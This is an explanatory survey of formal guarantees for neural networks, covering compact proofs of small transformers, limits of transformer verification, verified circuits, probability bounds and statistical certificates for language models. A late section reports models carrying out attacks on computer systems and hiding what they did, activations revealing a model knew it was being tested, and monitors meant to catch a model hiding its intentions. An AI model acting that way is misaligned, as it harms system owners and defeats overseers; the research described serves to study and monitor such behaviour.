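Much of this loss comes from finding each part's worst case separately, which is also why interval bounds are loose. Suppose one part of a calculation adds y and another subtracts it, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the separate minimums, 0 and −10, gives a lower bound of −10. The averaging trick in the table reduces this loss. If the first part depends almost entirely on y, the program can move the first part's average value for each y into the second part before looking for the worst case, so that the two still cancel. This raised the guaranteed accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 without making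 the proof noticeably longer.

The advantage over brute force grows quickly with input length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Sampling estimates the same networks' accuracy at 99.5% but can't guarantee it.

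### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

Unexplained dimensionality is the number of values that the program still has to calculate once the structure used in the proof is taken as given. For brute force, these are the 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs only the entries of five tables that describe attention, copying and the direct path. Three are 64 by 64 and two are 64 by 4, for a total of 12,800 entries, or about 2¹⁴.

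Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing the proof and found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, but the relationship is loose. Simplifying the attention table to a single pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, roughly halved the unexplained dimensions but made the proof slightly longer and lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 0.702 to 0.675. The program still had to calculate the whole copying table, which Gross and colleagues could not compress, partly because they didn't understand how the weights produce it.

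Proofs that used more of the mechanism usually guaranteed a lower accuracy, because every simplification discards some detail. Among proofs of similar length, though, the guaranteed accuracy was higher when the simplification matched the network better. It tended to be higher for networks whose attention table followed the single pattern more closely.

### Why small errors compound

The attention table is a product of four matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from these matrices, the rest looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, this noise could change the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its attention score, so the noise is normally too small to give a smaller number the higher score.

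Finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the four matrices, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid. Limiting the effect of each matrix separately is cheaper but gives much worse results:

| How the program limits the noise | Limit |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and inspect the result | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the most the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
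| Combine limits on the rows of each matrix | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 |

For the third row, the four matrices can stretch a vector by factors of up to about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product is about 30, which translates to a limit of 43 on the difference between two scores. With this limit, the program has to allow for a number six below the largest getting as much attention as the largest. A limit of 2,732 is useless because the scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440.

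Multiplying the separate limits assumes that each matrix sends its output in exactly the direction that the next one stretches most. Noise rarely lines up like this, but a proof has to rule out the possibility. When Gross and colleagues used the row-by-row limit of 97 in place of a tighter one, the guaranteed accuracy for this network fell from 0.635 to 0.293.

Additional layers make the problem worse, as they do for interval bounds. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the general form of the calculation:

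error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

Here K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose K is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01. The limit on the total error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.31 after five, 10.23 after ten, and more than 10,000 after twenty. If the right answer leads by 5 points, the proof fails at ten layers, even if the actual errors mostly cancel and stay well below 1.

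Better understanding might reveal why the errors cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks the cancellation has no short explanation. The errors may stay small only because they are unrelated, which is hard to prove without calculating them. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, which would give up certainty.

### Two accounts of the same network

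*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. In its main task, a network with one hidden layer receives x and y, two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, and must return the single rearrangement that has the same effect as combining them.

Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. One argued that the network multiplies matrices that represent the rearrangements. The other argued that each neuron sorts the rearrangements into sets called cosets and responds the same way to every member of a set. Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described real patterns in individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together.

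In their account, the score for a possible answer z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ and y⁻¹ are the rearrangements that undo x and y. When z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves the objects where they started, whatever x and y are. A network that followed the account exactly would therefore give the right answer the same lead on all 14,400 inputs, and one run would be enough to measure it.

Trained networks follow the account only approximately, so the proof has four steps:

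1. Build an ideal network that follows the account exactly.
2. Calculate the right answer's lead in the ideal network.
3. For each input, limit how much the trained network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the input as correct if the lead is larger than this limit.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The guaranteed accuracy was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. When the researchers inspected the weights, they found that a different 45 networks didn't match their explanation of the mechanism, for example because some of the neurons it requires were missing. The average guarantee was 0% for these 45 networks and 91.7% for the other 55.

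A proof based on the coset account gave 0% for all 100 networks. The team that proposed the account had used a more common test, altering parts of the network and checking whether its behaviour changed as expected, but this had not exposed the account's gaps. When Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which they knew the account couldn't hold, the results pointed in the same direction.

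### Addition with ReLU neurons

The transformer that finds the largest number has no ReLU neurons, which make up a large part of most transformers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. This transformer adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and returns the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles around a circle, but they had treated the ReLU layer as a black box.

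Yip and colleagues explain this layer as a way of estimating the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes a rectangle, and the rectangles add up to approximately this integral, with φ running from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

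This account makes a short proof possible because the error of a sum of rectangles depends on how the rectangles are spaced and how steep the curve is. For the part of the calculation that Yip and colleagues bound, the slope is at most 2 for all a, b and c, so one calculation covers every input. The length of that calculation is proportional to the number of neurons.

The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses four main values of k. The proof's upper bounds on the error range from 48% to 70% of the integral's average size. Running the network on every input shows that the actual error is only 3% to 5%, so the bounds are more than ten times too high. The errors of neighbouring rectangles often cancel, but Yip and colleagues didn't know how to account for this efficiently.

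The paper counts any limit on the error below 100% as informative, which is a low standard because a naive limit is 85%. In a larger set of networks, the median limit was 40% in the cases that fitted the explanation. The explanation therefore improves the proof substantially, but the limit still isn't tight. The limit also covers only one part of the network's calculation, so it doesn't guarantee how often the network adds correctly.

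### Automating the proofs

In these studies, people had to work out a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a procedure that could in principle work for any network with a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe the activations in many layers at once, using a shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof would follow these features from layer to layer and bound the error at each step.

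Features interact in ReLU neurons, which is one source of error. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's weighted sum and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1, but applying the ReLU to each contribution separately and adding the results gives 3. Considering every combination of features would take exponential time, so the procedure keeps only the feature with the largest contribution to each neuron and treats the others as error.

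The paper tests this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature accounted for 30% of the total contribution to a neuron on average. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this to 80% but increased its error in reproducing the activations by about 20%. In one layer, after a milder version of this training, the largest features alone preserved 63% of the performance achieved with all features, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder.

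These measurements were made on samples of text. The proof procedure gives informative bounds for single layers of ReLU neurons, but the errors are still too large for it to guarantee anything about the whole model.

### Does proof length measure understanding?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science to ask what makes one explanation better than another. They argue that compact proofs are a promising test because a short proof indicates that the explanation is simple, and a tight limit indicates that it is accurate. Anyone can shorten a proof by accepting a looser limit, so a better explanation has to improve the trade-off between length and tightness. The best evidence for this view is the study of rearrangements, which Jaburi also worked on.

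A short proof with a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation of the network's mechanism, but only for the parts that the proof uses. In the study of rearrangements, the bound could be tight only if the trained network stayed close to the ideal one on nearly every input. The cubic proof for the largest-number task guarantees 95.3% accuracy without using the fact that attention rises with a number's size, so it would not be evidence for that part of the mechanism.

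Failing to find such a proof is much weaker evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues say this about the coset explanation, which gave a limit of 0% even though its observations about individual neurons were correct. They acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. The limit also depends on the mathematician's skill, as the averaging trick shows. And if a network's errors stay small for no simple reason, even a complete description of its mechanism might not lead to a short proof.

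Proof length also doesn't include the work of finding the proof. In the sub-cubic proofs, the program looks up cutoffs in a table. Gross and colleagues count the operations needed to check that the cutoffs work but not those needed to find them, and their simple method for finding them takes longer than brute force. Leaving out this search is reasonable for measuring how well an explanation compresses a network's behaviour, but it makes proof length a poor measure of how much effort a guarantee would save in practice.

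*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of its description instead of the length of a proof, and measuring its faithfulness separately. This avoids penalising an explanation because nobody has found a good way to bound its errors. But a short, faithful description doesn't by itself guarantee anything about untested inputs.

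Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe scaling compact proofs to much larger models as an open problem. One approach is to fine-tune a network to match its explanation more closely, much as certified training makes a network easier to verify. They list this as forthcoming work by Jaburi and others.

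## What has been proved about language models?

The transformers in the compact-proof studies take at most 20 numbers as input. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, takes up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens. Verifiers have proved robustness for transformers far smaller than GPT-2, and in 2026 a researcher proved several properties of one circuit in a modified model of GPT-2's size. Claims about what happens inside today's largest models still rest on experiments.

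### Why prompts and attention cause trouble

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in the worst case, a verifier that can only run the model has to try every allowed prompt, because any prompt it skips could be the one that breaks the property. To do better, it has to reason from the weights, which means analyzing attention.

An attention head in GPT-2 scores a pair of tokens by multiplying 64 numbers from one token by the corresponding 64 numbers from the other and adding the products. If each number can change by up to r, each product changes by a linear part, which a verifier can track exactly, plus the product of two changes, which can be anywhere from −r² to r². Bounding these extra terms one by one leaves an uncertainty of up to 64r² in the score. If r is 0.3, that is 5.76 in either direction. GPT-2 divides the score by 8 before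 applying softmax, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.72. Because softmax is exponential, this uncertainty alone can double or halve a token's weight before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The head then multiplies the weights by other numbers that also depend on the prompt.

GPT-2 has 144 of these heads, in 12 layers, and 25 layer normalisations, which are also non-linear.

### Robustness proofs for small transformers

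Early work avoided checking a huge number of prompts by considering small changes to token vectors instead. A language model first turns each token into a vector, so a verifier can define a small region around the vectors of a given sentence, much as it does around the pixels of a photograph. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) bounded attention much more tightly than interval methods do, and the verifier DeepT (2021) continued this work. Neither method is complete, and their proofs don't cover replacing a word with another whose vector lies outside the region.

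Progress since then has been slow. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes transformer verification as at a very early stage. The vision transformers in the verification competition have about 70,000 parameters, while the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million.

### What no verifier can do for every transformer

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether any program can be both sound and complete for a basic problem about transformers: given a transformer that accepts or rejects texts, does it accept at least one text? Many other questions include this one. For example, a set of spam words is a sufficient reason for a filter to reject a message if the filter accepts no text that contains all of them.

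For a kind of transformer that theorists often study, the problem of telling whether a transformer accepts any text at all is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Sälzer and colleagues prove this using puzzles in which tiles must fill a shape without breaking rules about which tiles may be neighbours. They show how to build, for a given puzzle, a transformer that accepts a text only if the text describes a correct solution. An algorithm that could always tell whether a transformer accepts anything could therefore tell whether each such puzzle has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

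These transformers can read texts of any length, but real models have a maximum length. That limit makes the problem decidable, since a program could in principle try every text. The problem is then NP-complete, like the verification of ReLU networks, if its complexity is measured in terms of the length limit. It is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time, if its complexity is measured in terms of the number of digits in that limit.

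Real models also store each number in a fixed number of bits. This makes the problem decidable even without a limit on length, because the codes for token positions must eventually repeat. But the problem is still NEXPTIME-hard, and NEXPTIME is known to be larger than NP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it even if P equals NP. Unlike the old lower bound for ReLU networks, this one doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the hypothesis's refutation in October 2026 doesn't affect it.

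The theorems are worst-case results about encoders, which classify text rather than generate it. They don't rule out incomplete verification methods, or complete methods for transformers designed to be easy to verify.

### A small model with circuits a solver can check

Neel Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* approaches verification through model design. The two tasks are closing a quotation with the right mark, single or double, and closing a bracket with the right type, square or curly. Somani's claims cover only the choice between the two candidate tokens in each task, not whether the model would rank a third token above both.

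For each circuit, Somani tries to prove four properties over a fixed list of prompts:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program on every prompt.
- **Invariance:** changing details that don't matter, such as the words inside the quotation, never changes the choice.
- **Edge necessity:** for every connection in the circuit, there is at least one prompt on which deleting it changes the choice.
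- **Robustness:** the choice stays the same when every entry of the final residual changes by up to ε. The residual is the vector that each layer of a transformer adds to, and the model computes its token scores from the final version.

Without a normalisation step at the end, the last property has a simple formula. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the residual's entries plus a constant. If the right token has weights u₁, u₂, … and the wrong one has weights v₁, v₂, …, changes of up to ε can reduce the right token's lead by at most ε × Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|. The choice is therefore safe for any ε below

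lead / Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|

With a lead of 3 and a sum of 150, for instance, the certified radius is 0.02.

Somani began with a transformer that has about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and uses sparsemax instead of softmax. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the number set so that the remaining weights add up to 1. The scores 1, 0.5 and −1 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0, whereas softmax would give about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Because sparsemax is piecewise linear, a solver can handle it the same way as a ReLU.

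Each task has 128 possible inputs. The solver proved all four properties for a quote circuit with three edges and a bracket circuit with six. But when Somani trained another model with the same design, the robustness check returned "unknown" for half the inputs, although no actual failure was found. The design used piecewise-linear normalisation, and the proof method failed whenever a small change could move the model from one linear piece to another. Training without normalisation removed the problem and reduced the number of logical statements per edge from about 113,000 to 66,000. Replacing the attention heads with short programs in a later version cut the number to about 31,000.

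### Looking for a circuit at GPT-2's size

Somani then trained a model of GPT-2's size with sparsemax attention and LeakyReLU, an activation that multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Over another 5,000 training steps, Somani gradually replaced the input-dependent divisors in all 25 normalisations with fixed constants. The replacement raised the model's prediction loss by 0.0087, so the probability it gave the correct next token fell by less than 1% on average.

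The next step was to find a small circuit for each task. Somani chose circuits on one set of prompts and tested them once on new prompts. After each round, the test prompts joined the set used for choosing, and the next round used a fresh test:

| Prompts used to choose | New test prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
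| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The final quote circuit had 17 edges and failed on one prompt. The final bracket circuit made no mistakes, but it had 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads, so it explained almost nothing. Both tasks require finding the opening symbol and copying its type. Somani concludes that the circuits differ because the trained model spreads the two behaviours over its parts differently, not because one task is more complicated.

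The quote results also show that passing every prompt in a test is weak evidence that a circuit is exact. By the 3/n rule, a circuit that passes 256 random prompts could still fail on up to about 1.2% of all such prompts. One failure in 512 is well within that range.

### Building a circuit instead

The multiplications inside attention made even a small circuit hard to verify at this size, so Somani changed the model again. Short programs replaced the two attention heads in the quote circuit, choosing which positions to read based only on the tokens and their positions. For a given prompt, each program's choice is fixed, and the rest of the head is linear.

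Retraining the whole model around these programs restored the right answers, but removing both programs did not change the full model's choices. The programs were unnecessary because other parts of the network could already do most of the work of the two heads they replaced. Before any replacement, the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly with both heads removed.

Somani then froze every parameter outside the two program heads and trained only the parameters that control what those heads read and write. With the programs switched off, the model behaves exactly as it did before this training. The training therefore cannot have created another route, but the old backup route remains.

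After this adjustment, one of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit has three edges, which lead from the token vectors to the first layer's feedforward block, which contains LeakyReLU neurons, then to the remaining program head, and finally to the scores for the two quotation marks.

For each prompt, the verifier uses exact fractions to calculate which side of zero the input to each LeakyReLU falls on. The circuit then reduces to ordinary arithmetic, with no cases left to search. Checking all four properties on 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds, whereas just building the earlier encoding for one prompt took more than eight minutes. The circuit chose correctly on every prompt, and deleting any of its edges changed the choice on 640 of them. It was robust at ε = 0.01 on every prompt, with certified radii from 0.01515 to 0.0364.

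### What the 1,280 prompts establish

The proof covers a model that Somani built for the purpose, on prompts that Somani listed in advance. Somani also used those prompts to choose and adjust the circuit, so they provide no independent evidence about other prompts. Somani reports a counterexample outside the list, an artificial prompt of three tokens. The modifications also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, where it gives the correct next token about 10% less probability on average than the unmodified GPT-2 that Somani trained for comparison.

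On a finite list, running the circuit could settle the first three properties, apart from rounding errors. Robustness is different because it covers infinitely many residual vectors. But it only allows changes after the last layer, so this part of the proof doesn't have to cover attention or any neuron. It doesn't show that the choice stays the same if the prompt changes, and there is no obvious way to tell what change in wording a radius of 0.015 in the final residual corresponds to.

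The proof establishes that the circuit, run alone, performs the task exactly on the listed prompts, which is more than the circuits found by search achieved. It doesn't establish that the circuit is the reason the full model chooses correctly, because the model also has a backup route.

In a separate experiment, Somani used a solver to show that an explanation of a circuit was wrong. Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate a quote-tracking circuit from earlier research, then compared the network with a simple program that agreed with all the examples used to choose it. The solver found an input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the program chose a double quotation mark but both the circuit and its imitation chose a single one. For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that the program and the imitation agreed on every input in a bounded set.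 This proof covers the imitation, and Somani linked the imitation to the original circuit by comparing the two on every input in that set.

### Programs that behave like transformers

If transformers are too hard to check, another option is to verify a simpler program that does the same job. Theorists have developed a small programming language called C-RASP, whose programs can count how many earlier positions in a text meet some condition. They conjecture that C-RASP can express exactly the tasks that transformers can learn on short texts and still perform correctly on longer ones.

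For example, a program can recognise balanced brackets by counting the opening and closing brackets seen so far and recording an error wherever there are more closing than opening ones. At the end, it accepts the text if the counts are equal and there were no errors. The text "[ ] ] [" has two of each, but the program rejects it because of the error at the third symbol.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) translates these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems that has powerful verification tools. One such tool, Kind 2, can try to prove that two programs accept exactly the same texts, whatever their length. Such a proof is much stronger than any check on 1,280 prompts. The general problem is undecidable, so the tool won't always reach an answer.

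They also find programs automatically. Their search starts with a program, makes small random edits, and usually keeps those that classify more examples correctly or make the program simpler. On balanced brackets, a search with 1,000 examples produced a program that classified 99.5% of the test examples correctly. In another experiment, the search had access to a correct but unnecessarily complicated program. Whenever Kind 2 found a text on which the two programs disagreed, the search added it to its examples. After 21 rounds, it produced a simpler program that Kind 2 proved correct for bracket strings of any length. This procedure succeeded on 15 of 18 tasks within five minutes each.

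The search learns these programs directly from examples, not from a trained transformer, so a proof about one of the programs establishes nothing about any particular language model. To transfer the result, someone would have to prove that the model and the program agree, which again requires verifying the model itself.

### From a transformer to an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues aim to turn the transformer itself into a weighted automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads a text and multiplies weights along the way. Algorithms for comparing and checking such machines already exist.

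The method has two steps and covers only one-layer transformers. Attention divides one sum over the earlier tokens by another, so the first step is to describe a network that reads the tokens in order and keeps a running total of each sum. However, the totals depend on the last token, because attention compares every earlier token with it. A network that reads from left to right would need separate totals for each possible last token, which the method doesn't address.

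In the second step, they make a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on that beginning joined to that ending. If the rows follow only a few basic patterns, a small automaton can reproduce the table exactly. Otherwise, a small automaton can only approximate the table, with an error that depends on what a few patterns can't capture.

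With GPT-2's vocabulary and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, the table would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, or more than six billion billion entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried the method on real transformers because of the computation it would require. They suggest estimating the patterns from part of the table, which would take less computation but weaken the guarantee.

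### Bounding what an unmodified model will write

Neither route has yet produced a proof about an ordinary language model. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a method that calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's reply meets some condition. It uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token, so the network doesn't have to be encoded. The method can apply to models larger than GPT-2 because it doesn't require a small or modified model.

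Suppose a reply must not reveal a password. At the start, the probability of meeting this condition could be anything from 0 to 1. If the method finds a reply that has probability 0.5 and doesn't reveal the password, the lower limit rises to 0.5. If it then finds one that has probability 0.2 and does reveal it, the upper limit falls to 0.8. The replies it hasn't examined account for the remaining 0.3.

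The method always extends the most probable unfinished reply, which the paper proves is the best order. The limits it gives are valid whenever it stops. Drawing replies at random and adding up their probabilities in the same way also gives valid limits, but it wastes effort whenever the same reply is drawn again.

The limits are useful only if a manageable number of replies account for most of the probability. If a model gives each token of its most likely reply a probability of 90%, a 100-token reply has a probability of only about 0.00003, so the limits would narrow very slowly. The guarantee also covers only one prompt. Rewording the request requires a new calculation, so the problem of 10⁴⁷ prompts remains.

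### What researchers can say about the largest models

Interpretability research at the companies that build the largest models has been moving away from the complete account that a proof would need. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Anthropic's team had long hoped to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

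One reason Lindsey gives is that safety work needs interpretability now. Models have carried out unwanted actions, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide what they had done, and investigators need to find out why. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes inspecting activations directly more important.

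Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together to translate activations into sentences. One copy writes a description of an activation vector, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although the model had not said so.

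If a vector can be reconstructed well from its description, the description carries information about the vector, but its words may not mean what a reader takes them to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so they checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changed.

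Another tool, the Jacobian lens, uses a linear calculation to read out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. It measures how small changes in a layer affect later ones and averages the results over many positions in sample texts. Some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Unlike CROWN's linear bounds, the lens has no guaranteed limit on its error for any particular prompt.

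This matters more for a monitor than for an investigation. An investigator who wants to know why a model did something on one occasion can change the suspected cause and run the model again. A monitor has to work on prompts that nobody has tried, and its developers have only samples from which to estimate how often it fails. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

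A faster solver wouldn't be enough to certify such a monitor. The property to prove would be something like "whenever the model is hiding its intentions, the alarm goes off", and nobody yet knows how to write "the model is hiding its intentions" as a condition on activations.

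## What guarantees lie between a proof and a sample?

Verifiers can't yet prove much about the largest models, and a model can pass every test and still have a rare failure that the tests missed. Several kinds of guarantee fall between proof and testing. They are less certain than a proof but cover larger models or allow shorter explanations, and they rest on assumptions that an adversary or a change in the inputs may break.

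### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a more stable one. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to it many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. As *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, it then gives the same class to every input within some distance of the image. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. *Position* (2025) gives the formula for the guaranteed radius:

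R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is a lower limit on the probability of the most common class, and pB is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, the two converted values are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is about 1.16.

Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The formula comes from the worst case, in which the boundary between the classes is flat and the cloud moves straight towards it. If 99% of the copies start on the right side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the cloud's centre. Moving the cloud that far leaves half the copies on each side. With any other boundary and the same starting probabilities, the same move would leave at least half the copies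 in the right class. The argument doesn't use the network's weights, so it works for a network of any size.

The probabilities come from sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class, pA is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is still only 1.91. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that sampling usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, with a false certificate rate usually below 0.1%. It describes even that rate as too high for security-critical uses, and proposes networks that limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input, which gives a guarantee without sampling.

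Smoothing was providing guarantees on ImageNet by 2019, when Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times the speed, because its method calculates much of the noise's effect from a linear approximation of the network. But a radius of 0.5 is small for an image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If the change is spread evenly, each value can move by about a third of one brightness level out of 255.

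Within the radius, the guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows the weights, apart from the small chance of a false certificate. It doesn't cover larger changes, such as moving the whole picture sideways. It still holds if people start submitting different kinds of photographs, because the program computes a new radius for each one, though it may certify a smaller share of them. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so anyone who deploys the original instead to save computing time has no guarantee.

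Smoothing can also protect a filter for harmful prompts against small edits and added suffixes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million samples per prompt, and its full set of tests took about two weeks on eight GPUs. The 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately. If each bound had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure among 50 prompts would be about 40%.

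### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

Another approach is to certify how often a model behaves well on prompts drawn from a stated distribution. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for bias between demographic groups. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) does it for questions built from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things.

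*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining such distributions. One of its programs builds a graph of harmful questions, linking those with similar meanings. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation, and the certificate bounds the probability that the model gives at least one harmful reply during it.

The certifier draws independent prompts, counts the good replies and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends the reasoning behind the 3/n rule to tests with some failures. For example, if 30 of 300 replies are harmful, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 14%. The certifier doesn't need access to the weights, so the size of the model affects only the compute needed to run it.

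The published certificates often show high failure rates. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that handles images and text, gives unsafe or incorrect driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. On their adversarial prompts, Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. *BEAVER* combines its guaranteed bounds for single prompts with a statistical bound over 300 prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in its privacy test are risky for each of five models. Raising the confidence to 99% lowers the bounds by only one or two percentage points.

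A few hundred samples can easily establish that a failure rate is high, but not that it is low, and a poor choice of formula makes a low rate even harder to establish. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality and warns that the inequality can greatly overestimate the failure rate, so developers might abandon a model that is safe enough. After 1,000 tests without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 3.9% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, compared with 0.3% from the 3/n rule.

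When harmful replies are very rare, sampling usually finds none, and the lower limit is then zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers the model towards harmful replies to get a higher limit that is still rigorous.

All these bounds assume that nobody adjusted the model to suit the test sample. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) relaxes this assumption for judges, which are models that grade other models' replies. A judge can be tuned on the certification sample, but the bound gets looser as the tuning takes more bits to describe. Full fine-tuning usually takes too many bits for the bound to be useful.

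A certificate of this kind no longer holds if the distribution changes. The PAC-Bayes paper says its certificates must be recomputed if someone changes the model that writes the replies, its sampling settings or the prompts. The distribution can include jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), but the bound then covers them only in the proportions specified. An attacker who finds a jailbreak that works can send it every time, and the bound does not apply to that new distribution.

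### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold using examples whose outcomes are already known. Suppose a program measures a network's error on 99 such examples and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. If a new example comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The new error therefore has at least a 90% chance of being within the threshold, whatever the network is.

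Kaulen and colleagues describe a statistical mode of the verifier NNV that is based on this idea. A verifier can run the network on inputs sampled from the allowed region and compute a range that should contain the output for, say, 99.9% of inputs drawn the same way. A counterexample could still lie in the remaining 0.1%, where an adversary would look for it.

For language models, the method often certifies very little. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) lets a model leave questions unanswered to keep its error rate below a target. If the average error is μ and the target is α, the model must leave at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions unanswered, even if it skips only those it would get wrong. On question answering, the average error was 62%, so a 10% target would require skipping at least 58% of the questions. On three difficult tasks, the method certified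 almost nothing at the 10% target and between 8% and 16% of the tested configurations at a 30% target.

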